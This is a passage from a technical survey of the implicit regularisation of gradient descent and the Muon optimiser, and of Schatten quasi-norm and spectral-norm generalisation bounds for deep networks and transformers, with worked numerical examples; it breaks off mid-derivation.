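Gradient descent often finds simple solutions even without any penalty, a tendency called implicit regularisation. Many researchers hoped to describe it as minimising some norm. Their usual test case is matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix when only some entries are known. We write the matrix as a product of L factors, start with small factors and train them to match the known entries. An early conjecture was that this procedure finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

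Razin and Cohen found a counterexample to every conjecture of this type. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), they prove that for some matrix completion problems and any depth of 2 or more, all norms and quasi-norms of the learned matrix grow towards infinity, while its rank essentially falls towards the minimum. This happens with probability at least 1/2 over the random initial weights.

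A matrix's norm can grow while its rank effectively falls. Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix must have off-diagonal entries of 1 and a lower-right entry of 0, and its upper-left entry x is unknown. The determinant is −1 for every x, so the two singular values always multiply to 1. At x = 0 both equal 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix has a larger norm but is much closer to rank 1.

If gradient descent takes very small steps and starts from small factors whose singular values match, it cannot change the sign of the product's determinant. A random start gives a positive determinant half the time. As training brings the off-diagonal entries to 1 and the lower-right entry to 0, the determinant can stay positive only if the upper-left entry, x, grows without limit.

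A Schatten penalty would instead favour x = 0 at every depth, because the singular values multiply to 1 and Σσᵢ^{2/L} is smallest when they are equal, which happens at x = 0. At L = 4 the per-layer penalty is 2 for x = 0 and about 3.5 for x = 10. Explicit weight decay and plain gradient descent can therefore lead to opposite solutions of the same problem, and the theorem on weight decay does not describe training without it. Razin's thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), proposes that rank minimisation describes the implicit bias more usefully than minimising any norm does.

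### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a running average of each weight matrix's recent gradients, called the momentum. It orthogonalises the momentum by setting all of its nonzero singular values to 1. An ordinary gradient step moves the weights mostly along the few singular directions in which the gradient is largest, while a Muon step moves them equally far along all the singular directions of the momentum. Among all steps of spectral norm at most 1, the orthogonalised gradient reduces the loss fastest to first order.

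Muon usually comes with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly at each step and leaves the loss unchanged. With learning rate η, decay λ and orthogonalised momentum O_t, one step is

$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t-\eta\,O_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t+\eta\lambda\Big(-\frac{O_t}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and a matrix of spectral norm 1/λ. If the old weights have spectral norm at most 1/λ, so do the new ones. If their norm exceeds 1/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the limit is 10 and any excess halves within about 700 steps. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) recounts that Sfyraki and Wang recognised this averaging in 2025 as the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for optimising inside a convex set.

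*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that, under Muon with weight decay λ, the weights converge to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the training loss subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The theorem assumes exact orthogonalisation, a loss with smoothly varying gradients, and learning rates that shrink but add up to infinity. A ReLU network's loss has kinks, so it does not meet the smoothness condition.

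Unlike the Schatten penalty, this constraint does not penalise singular values within the limit, so it allows a matrix with a thousand singular values of 1/λ as readily as a rank-1 matrix. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) tested whether Muon favours low-rank solutions in matrix sensing, the recovery of a matrix from a few linear measurements. In ten small random problems, Muon's solution had a nuclear norm 1.29 to 2.02 times the smallest possible value, and its singular values were much closer to equal than those of the minimum-norm solution. In one larger problem the ratio was 1.44.

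Without weight decay, the spectral norm can grow without limit. *MuonGS* (2026) gives an example with the loss exp(tr W) and starting weights −b·I, where I is the identity matrix. The gradient is always a positive multiple of I, so Muon with learning rate η subtracts η·I at every step, and the spectral norm after t steps is b + ηt. With b = 1 and η = 0.01, it reaches 101 after 10,000 steps. With weight decay λ = 0.1, it instead settles at 1/λ = 10.

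Real training shows similar growth. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) attribute the spectral norm's growth without weight decay to the matrix's rows getting longer, not more alike. *Musec* (2026) reports that a medium-sized language model trained with Muon at a high learning rate of 0.2 reached spectral norms of 300 to 400, while two methods that clip large singular values kept the norms below 10.

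Even with weight decay, the limit on each layer's spectral norm is too weak to make the 2017 margin bounds small. If ten layers each reach a limit of 10, the product of their spectral norms is 10¹⁰.

### Which margin Muon maximises

Other work studies Muon without weight decay. When a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, the usual losses approach zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the results concern the direction in which they grow. For linear classifiers, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin for a given Frobenius norm. Chen Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that Muon with exact orthogonalisation does the same for the spectral norm.

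Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, carried this over to deep networks. They showed that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin when the largest spectral norm among the layers is fixed. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The orthogonalisation is exact, and training is the continuous limit of very small steps with a shrinking learning rate.
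- Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, and the output varies smoothly with the weights. Squared ReLU units meet this condition, but ordinary ReLU units do not.
- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin stays positive in the limit.

The prediction was tested on two-layer networks trained to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. Muon reached the largest spectral-norm margin of the optimisers compared, with both ReLU and squared ReLU units. For ReLU networks, the theorem also requires the gradients of the outputs to converge, which they did not appear to do in these runs.

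Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, reach the opposite conclusion for Muon as used in practice. They prove that the weights converge to the Frobenius max-margin direction, because the updates eventually become ordinary gradient steps. To save computation, practical Muon divides its input G by ‖G‖_F + ε, where ε is a small constant (10⁻⁷ by default), and then applies a fixed polynomial five times, which pushes the singular values towards 1 without making them exactly 1. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the division no longer brings it up to a standard size, and the singular values are so close to zero that the polynomial only multiplies them by a constant.

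Suppose a linear classifier with weights W has one training example, the matrix diag(2, 1), which it scores as 2W₁₁ + W₂₂, and the score must be at least 1. The solution with the smallest Frobenius norm is diag(2/5, 1/5), where the ratio W₁₁/W₂₂ is 2. The solution with the smallest spectral norm is diag(1/3, 1/3), where the ratio is 1. With a positive ε, the ratio approached 2 in experiments. With ε set to zero and five steps of the standard polynomial, the ratio lies between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither solution.

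Wu and colleagues also show that the spectral preference returns if the number of polynomial steps grows with the logarithm of training time. Their guarantee with a fixed ε uses a simpler, cubic polynomial and would need 63 steps per update after 300,000 updates. It is not known whether the result also holds for the standard polynomial with a fixed ε.

The two theorems are compatible because one assumes exact orthogonalisation and the other a fixed approximation. But the result for practical Muon covers only linear classification with the full training set in every step. With the default settings, including momentum, and with logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, it requires a learning rate below about 3 × 10⁻²¹, whereas the language-model run above used 0.2. Without momentum, the limit is about 10⁻⁹ for the logistic loss and at most about 0.001 for the exponential loss. The update also becomes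 a plain gradient step only when the gradient's norm falls well below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which probably never happens with the noisy gradients of language-model training.

Weight decay still limits the spectral norm under the approximation. On inputs between 0 and 1, repeated use of the standard polynomial never gives a value above about 1.2, so the spectral norm stays below about 1.2/λ instead of 1/λ. The dispute is about which direction the weights take over very long training without weight decay.

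### Whether controlling a norm improves generalisation

Even when training keeps a norm small, the small norm may not be the cause of good generalisation, because an optimiser that changes a norm also changes much else. For example, *HTMuon* (2026) modifies Muon so that the singular values of the weights become less equal. In language models, the modified version performed better than Muon and had smaller spectral and Frobenius norms in every layer. This comparison cannot show whether the improvement came from the smaller norms, the changed spread of singular values or faster optimisation. Showing that the norm matters would require changing it while keeping the rest fixed. The earlier experiments, in which two optimisers gave similar test errors but very different norms, suggest that the effect could be small.

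Gronich and Vardi measured margins, not test error, and leave open when choosing an optimiser for the margin it tends to maximise would improve generalisation. Jacot's result on very deep networks gives a case in which a bias towards small weights is harmful. If the true function has bottleneck rank 2 and the network is deep enough, the solution with the smallest weights fits every training example but is close to rank 1.

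## Bounds in Schatten quasi-norms for nearly low-rank networks, 2024–2025

Weight decay favours low rank, at least in deep networks, and a low-rank matrix has few free parameters. A generalisation bound ought to be smaller for such networks. The 2017 bounds shrink with the rank but contain the product of all the layers' spectral norms. Bounds based on counting weights depend only logarithmically on that product but ignore the rank. Two groups sought bounds that shrink with the rank and depend only logarithmically on the product, one by limiting the rank directly and the other by limiting a Schatten quasi-norm.

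### A bound from the ranks

Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, studied networks whose weight matrices have limited spectral norm and limited rank. Limiting the rank does not improve the bounds from peeling proofs, because these proofs measure a layer by the longest vector it can produce from the randomly signed sum of its inputs. A rank-1 matrix aligned with that sum stretches it as much as any matrix of the same spectral norm.

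Pinto and colleagues therefore draw a separate normal random number for every output coordinate of every example. A matrix has to act in many directions to match all these numbers at once. If its spectral norm is at most s and its rank is at most r, its best match is s times the sum of the r largest singular values of a random matrix, and this sum grows with r.

Their proof adds one layer at a time with a chain rule due to Andreas Maurer. Let G_ℓ be the complexity of the first ℓ layers, and D_ℓ the largest distance between the outputs of two such partial networks on the training set. Then, for universal constants C₁ and C₂,

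$$G_\ell\le C_1\|A_\ell\|\,G_{\ell-1}+\frac{C_2}{n}\,D_{\ell-1}\,\|A_\ell\|_F\sqrt W .$$

A ReLU replaces some entries by zero, which cannot raise the rank of a product of matrices. The distance D therefore depends on the smallest rank so far, and not on a product of ranks. Each layer adds a term proportional to r√(W/n), and the total is at most a constant times

$$C_1^{L}\,B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|\Big)\,L\,r\,\sqrt{\frac Wn}.$$

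Without C₁^L, this bound is 14 for the running example, the same as the two 2017 bounds, because the example's rank equals its depth. For matrices of rank r, the 2017 bounds grow as √(L³rW) and this one grows as √(L²r²W), so this one is smaller only when the rank is below the depth.

The constant C₁ comes from the chain rule, and the proof multiplies by it once per layer. With C₁ = 2, the bound for the running example is about 14,000. Ledent and colleagues put C₁ at 11 or more, and C₁ = 11 would raise the bound to about 4 × 10¹¹. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that the factor comes from the proof technique, like the 2^L that Golowich and colleagues removed from the 2015 bound. An explicit version of the theorem in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still multiplies by a constant in every layer.

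Pinto and colleagues also apply their argument to neural collapse, in which the last layers of a trained classifier map all examples of a class to nearly the same point. With two classes, the collapsed layers have rank 1. The part of the network after the first collapsed layer is then a function of one variable, so by the rank-1 argument of Golowich and colleagues, the later layers do not appear in the bound.

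### From matrix completion to networks

The other approach began in matrix completion. Ledent and Alves (2024), in *Generalization Analysis of Deep Non-linear Matrix Completion*, asked how many known entries are enough if the Schatten quasi-norm of the m by n matrix is at most M, for p up to 1. They express the answer through

$$r=\Big(\frac{M}{\sqrt{mn}}\Big)^{\frac{2p}{2-p}} .$$

If the entries have typical size 1 and the matrix has k equal nonzero singular values, r is k for every p.

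When the known entries are a uniform random sample, about r(m + n) of them are enough, up to logarithmic factors. When some rows and columns appear much more often than others, the number needed rises to r^{1−p/2}(m + n)^{1+p/2}. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix with r = 10, uniform sampling needs 200,000 entries, while non-uniform sampling needs about 8.9 million at p = 1 and 2.5 million at p = 2/3. Weighting the rows and columns by how often they appear reduces the number to 200,000 again. In the experiments, p = 2/3 generally predicted much better than p = 1.

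These results rely on parametric interpolation, which treats the large singular values of a matrix as parameters to count and the small ones as a remainder with a small norm. In matrix completion, Ledent and Alves had to bound the Rademacher complexity directly because the readily available covering numbers would have given vacuous results. For networks, Ledent and colleagues found usable covering numbers for every p from 0 to 2.

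### Covering one layer

The class contains all m by d matrices A whose Schatten quasi-norm is at most M, and the training inputs have length at most B. We want a finite list of matrices such that, for every A in the class, some matrix on the list matches A's outputs to within ε in every coordinate on every training example.

Choose a threshold τ and split A into a part with the singular values above τ and a part with the rest. Each singular value above τ contributes more than τ^p to a sum that is at most M^p, so there are at most (M/τ)^p of them. A matrix of rank k is the product of an m by k and a k by d matrix, so it has about k(m + d) free parameters. Each parameter costs one logarithm, and the log covering number of the first part is about

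$$(m+d)\,\Big(\frac M\tau\Big)^{p}.$$

The second part has at most min(m, d) singular values, none above τ, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most τ²·min(m, d). A standard norm-based cover for linear functions, due to Tong Zhang, then has log covering number about

$$\frac{\tau^2B^2\min(m,d)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Raising τ shortens the list for the first part and lengthens it for the second. Since min(m, d) is at most m + d, the two are in balance when (M/τ)^p = τ²B²/ε², which gives

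$$\tau=M^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{B}\Big)^{\frac{2}{p+2}},\qquad \ln N(\varepsilon)\lesssim(m+d)\Big(\frac{MB}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}} .$$

The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithms. As p approaches 0, M^p becomes the rank and the right-hand side becomes (m + d) times the rank, which is the number of free parameters.

For example, a 1000 by 1000 matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01 has rank 1,000, so a parameter count based on exact rank gives no improvement. At p = 1 its quasi-norm is 19.9. For inputs of length 1 and ε = 0.1, the best singular-value threshold is about 0.58. The part of the matrix above the threshold contributes about 68,000 to the bound and the remainder about 34,000. The total is about 102,000, compared with a million for counting all the weights.

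### From one layer to the whole network

Ledent and colleagues cover the layers in order, as in the 2017 covering proof. The lemma bounds the error in each output coordinate separately, but the next layer's spectral norm limits how much that layer can magnify the length of the whole error vector. Errors of up to ε_ℓ in each of W coordinates can give an error vector of length √W·ε_ℓ, so every layer but the last needs a cover finer by a factor of √W.

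Write S for the product of the spectral norms, and give each layer an equal share of the permitted output error ε. Layer ℓ then needs precision ε divided by L√W and by the spectral norms of the later layers. Its inputs have length at most B times the spectral norms of the earlier layers. Let r_ℓ(p) be the sum of the p-th powers of the layer's singular values divided by ‖A_ℓ‖^p, the soft count of directions from the first section. Inserting all this into the lemma gives

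$$\ln N_\ell\lesssim\Big(\frac{L\,B\,S}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\;r_\ell(p)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}\;(2W)^{1+\frac{p}{p+2}} .$$

Adding up the layers and applying Dudley's integral yields the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies, for all choices of p₁, …, p_L between 0 and 2 at once,

$$\text{gap}\lesssim\Big(\frac L\gamma\Big)^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac Ln}\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(BS)^{\frac{2p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}}\,r_\ell(p_\ell)^{\frac{2}{p_\ell+2}}\,(2W)^{1+\frac{p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}}\right)^{1/2}+\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

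where p is the largest of the p_ℓ. The factor √L before the sum comes from the logarithm of a product over L layers. With it, the bound for full-rank matrices agrees with the lower bound PL on the VC dimension.

The product of spectral norms has the exponent p/(p + 2) in this bound, compared with 1 in the 2017 bounds. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 contribute a factor of 1,024 to the 2017 bounds, but here they contribute about 32 at p = 2, 10 at p = 1, 4 at p = 1/2 and 1 at p = 0. A smaller p weakens the effect of the norms but makes the soft count r_ℓ(p) larger.

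The best p depends on the trained singular values, so the union bound covers a grid of values of p in every layer as well as the norms. The grid is fine enough that rounding p at most doubles the main term, and in the running example it has about 24 values per layer. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* also lets the exponents be chosen after training, for each type of weight matrix and each layer.

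A linear network needs a cover only for its end-to-end matrix, which removes most of the dependence on depth. For d inputs, C classes and factors B₁, …, B_L, the theorem on weight decay turns the bound into

$$\text{gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\Big(\frac{B}{\gamma}\Big)^{\frac{2}{L+1}}\Big(\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^L\|B_\ell\|_F^2\Big)^{\frac{L}{L+1}}\frac{C+d}{n}} .$$

When the weight-decay penalty is minimised, the average in the middle of the formula approaches the rank of the end-to-end matrix as the depth L grows. With 1,000 classes, 2,000 inputs and rank 10, the formula gives a count of about 30,000 parameters instead of 2 million. For the same linear network, the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound has an extra factor of L^{3/2}.

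### What the choice of p is worth

The table shows the theorem evaluated for ten layers, each with the nearly low-rank matrix above (ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01). Everything else is as in the running example. The fourth column is each layer's term multiplied by L^{2p/(p+2)}, the square of the theorem's outer factor.

| p | Soft count r(p) | Term per layer | Term with the factor in L | Bound |
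|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 63 |
| 1/2 | 109 | 0.39 million | 0.98 million | 44 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 0.19 million | 0.86 million | 41 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 0.28 million | 2.8 million | 75 |

The bound is smallest, at about 41, when p is near 0.85. At p = 0 the 990 tiny singular values count in full. At p = 2 they hardly count, but the width enters with the power 3/2. The factor in L makes p = 2 the worst choice in the table, though without that factor it would give a far smaller bound than p = 0.

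The improvement from 63 to 41 requires spectral norms close to 1. If their product exceeds about 7, p = 0 gives the smallest value for this matrix, so the soft count of directions no longer helps.

### The bounds side by side

The next table compares the bounds from this and earlier sections, omitting constants and logarithms. The first numeric column uses the running example, whose matrices each have exactly ten nonzero singular values. The second adds 990 singular values of 0.01 to every matrix. The third doubles every weight matrix in the original running example while keeping the margin at 1.

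| Bound | Running example | With 990 small singular values | With all weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling, 2015 | 460,000 | 480,000 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Peeling inside an exponential | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1.4 million |
| Covering, 2017 | 14 | 14 | 14,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, 2017 | 14 | 14 | 14,000 |
| Pinto and colleagues, with C₁ set to 1 | 14 | 140 | 14,000 |
| Counting all weights | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Ledent and colleagues, best p | 6.3 | 41 | 6.3 |

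For exactly low-rank matrices, the theorem of Ledent and colleagues gives the smallest value, and the best choice is p = 0. The result is 6.3, the same figure we got in the second section by counting the 200,000 free parameters. The theorem shows that one may use the ranks found after training.

In the second column, adding the small singular values barely changes the 2017 bounds, because their squares add only 0.099 to a squared Frobenius norm of 10. The Schatten bound rises to 41, close to the 45 from counting every weight. For these matrices, the Schatten bound is never the smallest, whatever the spectral norms. The 2017 bounds are smaller when the product of the spectral norms is below about 3, and the bound from counting all the weights is smaller when the product is above that.

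The Schatten bound is tighter when the small singular values are much smaller and the spectral norms are moderately above 1. Suppose the 990 small singular values are each a ten-thousandth of the largest, and every layer has spectral norm 1.2, for a product of about 6.2. With the best p, the Schatten bound is then about 32, compared with 45 from counting weights and 88 from the 2017 bounds. These gaps are small next to the omitted constants, so the comparison shows only the kind of network for which interpolation can help.

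### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ledent and colleagues computed the bounds for trained networks, again without constants and logarithmic factors. They plotted the values on a logarithmic scale instead of listing them, so their results mainly concern how the bounds change with width.

The MNIST experiments used fully connected networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of width 300, 400, 500 or 700. To encourage low rank, each nonlinear layer was preceded by four linear layers, and weight decay was set as high as possible while keeping accuracy at or above 90%. The margin was the largest that at most 10% of the training examples failed to reach. Accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed roughly constant across the widths. The new bounds grew more slowly with width than all the others, including the closest competitor, a bound from *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* based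 on the number of weights. The weight matrices were close enough to exactly low rank that even the new bound with p = 0 improved on that competitor.

The method worked on networks trained to have low rank, using additional linear layers and strong weight decay. Without these, its advantage could be smaller.

For CIFAR-10, they trained networks with three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected layers. The last layer had ten outputs, and the other fully connected layers had widths from 100 to 1,000. They constrained every spectral norm to 1, which favours bounds that contain the product of these norms, and chose a margin that reduced accuracy by one percentage point. They trained only one network per width, so the results do not show how much the bounds vary between runs.

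In the widest network, the best p was often 0 for the convolutional layers and larger for the fully connected layers. Convolutional layers have fewer weights, so there is less to gain from reducing the bound's dependence on the parameter count. Their spectral norms also tend to be large because the same filter acts at many positions, and this loosens the bound for any p above 0. Loss augmentation, which brings the measured lengths of hidden vectors into the bound, further reduced the effect of the norms.

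To see whether the bounds follow the test error, Ledent and colleagues also fixed p at the same value in all layers and divided each bound by its value at width 100, where the test error was 27.9%. The results for moderate p fell into three ranges:

- **Widths 100 to 300.** All the bounds grew about in proportion to the width.
- **Widths 300 to 700.** The new bounds stayed roughly level, as did the test error, while the count of weights kept growing.
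- **Widths 800 to 1,000.** The new bounds grew again and fluctuated more.

The fixed values of p that track test error best do not necessarily give the smallest bound. A value near 0 can give a smaller bound because the bound is then close to a parameter count, but this bound responds less to gradual decay of the singular values. The best p for a guarantee may therefore differ from the best p for ranking networks.

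Singular-value plots support the assumption that wide layers are nearly low-rank. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the singular values of a fully connected layer fell off more sharply in wider networks. Ledent and colleagues add that smaller networks and layers are not always close to low rank.

### What keeps the bound large

The term √(L³/n) comes from allowing the norms, the soft counts and the exponents to be chosen after training. It is only 0.14 for the running example, but the corresponding term in the explicit theorem is about 1.4, which makes that bound vacuous even without its main term. A separate theorem for p = 0 avoids the L³ because its union bound needs to cover only whole-number ranks and norms rounded up to whole numbers.

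The main term also has large constants, and with them the explicit theorem gives about 130,000 for the running example, compared with about 400,000 for the explicit 2017 theorem. Even without constants, reducing 6.3 to 1 would take 2 million training examples. A network like those in the MNIST experiment, with three hidden layers of width 700, gives about 1.8 without constants if every matrix has rank 10. Ledent and colleagues state that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one also optimises the bound aggressively. They suggest controlling the norms during training, cutting off small singular values afterwards, or using a prior that depends on data.

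The dependence on width remains at p = 2. For one layer, the lemma gives (m + d)·MB/ε, whereas a cover based on the Frobenius norm gives (MB/ε)² with no dimension outside the logarithm.

This leftover comes from one generous step in the lemma. The proof treats all min(m, d) small singular values as if each were as large as τ. But their p-th powers add up to at most M^p, so their squares add up to at most τ^{2−p}M^p. Using this estimate and setting τ = ε√(m + d)/B gives

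$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\lesssim(m+d)^{1-\frac p2}\Big(\frac{MB}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{p},$$

which still counts free parameters at p = 0 and becomes the Frobenius cover at p = 2. In the one-layer example above, with p = 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 8,900 instead of 68,000. The theorem of Ledent and colleagues uses the cruder estimate, so some of its looseness at intermediate p is avoidable. The improvement would not help the running example, where p = 0 is already the best choice.

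### Low-rank weights or low-rank features

Ledent and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem needs weight matrices of nearly low rank, while most research on the subject finds low rank in the features, the vectors that the hidden layers produce. If the vectors entering a layer span only ten of 1,000 dimensions, some rank-10 matrix gives the same outputs on the training data as the trained matrix. But the trained matrix can still have full rank if it keeps its random initial weights in the other 990 dimensions, which no training example uses.

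Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, make this their main objection to the rank-sparse bound. They credit it with removing the factor C₁^L, but regard its p = 0 case as close to a VC bound. Their own bound is, roughly,

$$\text{gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(w_\ell+w_{\ell-1})\,d_\ell},$$

where w_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ and d_ℓ is a soft count of the directions that the vectors entering the layer occupy. It has the same form as the p = 0 bound, with the rank of the features in place of the rank of the weights. In their experiments, the measure fell as networks grew larger, and in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 most layers had an effective rank near zero.

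The bound proved without extra assumptions depends on a count of directions over the unknown data distribution as well as the training set, so one cannot compute it from the training data alone. Li and Xu also prove a computable version, but it assumes that the training examples reveal the important directions of the features accurately enough. Whether trained networks satisfy this condition is an open problem.

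## Schatten and spectral constraints for transformers, 2022–2026

The networks in the earlier sections multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. A transformer also multiplies parts of its input by each other, which changes how an error in the weights spreads through the network. Norm-based bounds for transformers therefore need a new step in the covering proof, and the first proofs also had to account for the length of the input text.

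### How attention changes the covering argument

A transformer reads a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token s has a vector x_s with W coordinates. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence:

$$y_t=\sum_{s=1}^{T} a_{ts}\,A_V x_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{e^{\,x_t\cdot A_{QK}x_s}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}e^{\,x_t\cdot A_{QK}x_u}} .$$

The number x_t·A_QK x_s measures how relevant token s is to token t. In practice a query matrix multiplies x_t and a key matrix multiplies x_s, but only their product A_QK affects the output. The formula on the right, called the softmax, turns the T scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The value matrix A_V determines what each token contributes to the average. A feedforward layer then applies an activation function and another matrix, A_M, to each token separately. An attention layer and a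 feedforward layer together form a block, and L is now the number of blocks.

None of these matrices grows with T, but a careless proof gives a bound that does. If every token has Euclidean norm 1, the whole sequence has norm √T, so treating it as one long input to the 2017 covering bound would multiply the result by about 32 for T = 1,000.

The softmax can avoid this problem because, if no score changes by more than η, the attention weights change by at most 2η in total, however many tokens there are. For two tokens with equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.55 and 0.45, a total change of about 0.1, which is within the limit of 0.2.

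We can therefore follow an error token by token. Suppose every token has length at most 1 and moves by at most r. Each score involves two tokens, so it moves by at most 2‖A_QK‖r, and the weights move by at most 4‖A_QK‖r in total. The vectors they average have length at most ‖A_V‖, and these vectors also move by up to ‖A_V‖r. With a ReLU, a token's vector after the whole block moves by at most

$$\|A_M\|\,\|A_V\|\,\big(1+4\|A_{QK}\|\big)\,r .$$

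This block factor, C, plays the same role as a layer's spectral norm in the 2017 proof. If all the spectral norms are 1, C is 5, so ten blocks could magnify an error about 10 million times, whereas ten ordinary layers of spectral norm 1 could not magnify it at all.

The calculation requires tokens of length at most 1 in every block, which the proofs ensure with a normalisation step that shortens any longer vector to length 1. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, by Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), notes that the bound would depend more heavily on the spectral norms without this step. *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers* (2022) likewise attributes its bound's much weaker dependence on depth to normalisation.

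### Removing the sequence length

Edelman and colleagues used the token-by-token argument to obtain a bound that depends only logarithmically on the sequence length T. Their cover must be accurate on all nT tokens in the training set, but for matrices of limited norm, the logarithm of the cover's size, ln N, grows only logarithmically with the number of points. For n = 50,000, going from one token per example to 1,000 raises ln(nT) from 10.8 to 17.7 and the bound by about 28%.

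The later, published version limits the spectral norm and the (2,1) norm of every matrix. Its main term grows as the (2,1) norm times C^L·L^{3/2}, much like the 2017 covering bound with C in place of the spectral norm. Edelman and colleagues say that spectral norms of at most 1 avoid exponential growth with depth. This condition is not quite enough with the block factor above, because if ‖A_QK‖ is 1, the product of the other two norms must be at most 1/5.

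A logarithmic dependence on T suits tasks in which only a few tokens matter. To test this, transformers were trained to compute the logical AND of three hidden positions in a string of random bits. The number of examples they needed grew more slowly than the length of the string. On 400-bit strings, a network trained on 100 examples overfitted, and one trained on 200 learned the rule.

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, removed T altogether by limiting the (1,1) norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries. If this sum is at most b, Maurey's lemma gives a list of matrices that approximates A itself to within ε in Frobenius norm, with

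$$\ln N\le\frac{b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln(2W^2+1).$$

If a matrix is within ε of A, its outputs are within ε of A's on every token of norm at most 1, so the list does not depend on which tokens appear in the training set or how many there are.

For W = 1,000, n = 50,000 and T = 1,000, replacing ln(WnT) with ln(2W² + 1) lowers the bound by a factor of only about 1.3. But the (1,1) norm, which replaces the (2,1) norm, can be up to √W ≈ 32 times as large. For a matrix from the running example with entries of equal magnitude, it is about 3,160 instead of 100.

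Trauger and Tewari also trained a single attention layer with two heads (attention computations run in parallel) to find the majority among nine hidden positions, using 300 examples. Neither the sum of absolute weights nor the generalisation gap showed a trend as the sequences grew from 20 to 200 tokens. These results fit the theorem, although one small layer on artificial data is a limited test.

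In *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, Truong (2024) used the rank of the weight matrices to remove a factor of ln n from the bound. For W by W matrices of rank r with bounded spectral norm, the log covering number at scale ε is about r(2W − r), the number of free parameters, times a logarithm of 1/ε. This is smaller than the norm-based estimate at fine scales but larger at coarse ones. Using the smaller of the two at each scale makes Dudley's integral converge, so the bound falls as 1/√n instead of ln(n)/√n. The constant contains a logarithm of the parameter count, so the gain matters only when n is much larger than that count. The result covers a single attention layer.

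| Bound | Constraint on the matrices | Blocks | Sequence length | Dependence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | spectral and (2,1) norms | any number | ln T | √T |
| Trauger and Tewari | spectral and (1,1) norms | any number | none | ln T |
| Truong | norms and rank | one | none | ln n |

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) bounds the excess risk, the amount by which a network's error exceeds that of the best network in its class, at the faster rate of 1/n.

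### A separate exponent for every matrix

All of these multi-block bounds contain C^L in full. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, by Mana Sakai and Masaaki Imaizumi (May 2026), reduces its power by carrying over the Schatten bound of Ledent and colleagues. Let each of the 3L weight matrices A have its own exponent p between 0 and 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every transformer whose spectral norms stay below fixed limits satisfies, for all choices of the exponents at once,

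$$\text{gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\ln(nT)}{n}}\ \sum_{A}\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{p}\Big)^{\frac{1}{p+2}}\big(C^{L}L\big)^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\,W^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}}+\frac{(\ln n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+L\ln(L+\ln W)}{n}} .$$

The outer sum runs over the query-key, value and feedforward matrices of all blocks. The theorem assumes a bounded loss with limited slope and excludes nonzero matrices with exponentially small spectral norms. The network outputs one number by applying a final weight vector to a designated token, and covering that vector produces the second term.

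At p = 0, a matrix contributes √(rank × W), and C^L disappears. At p = 2, it contributes the square root of its Frobenius norm times √(C^L·L)·W^{3/4}. The third term includes a penalty for choosing the exponents after training. For 12 blocks of width 768 and n = 50,000, that penalty is about 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the corresponding term √(L³/n) in the bound for ordinary networks.

The proof builds a list for each matrix from the one-layer Schatten cover. Suppose the listed matrices reproduce A_QK x to within ε_QK and A_V x to within ε_V for every token x. An approximate attention layer then satisfies

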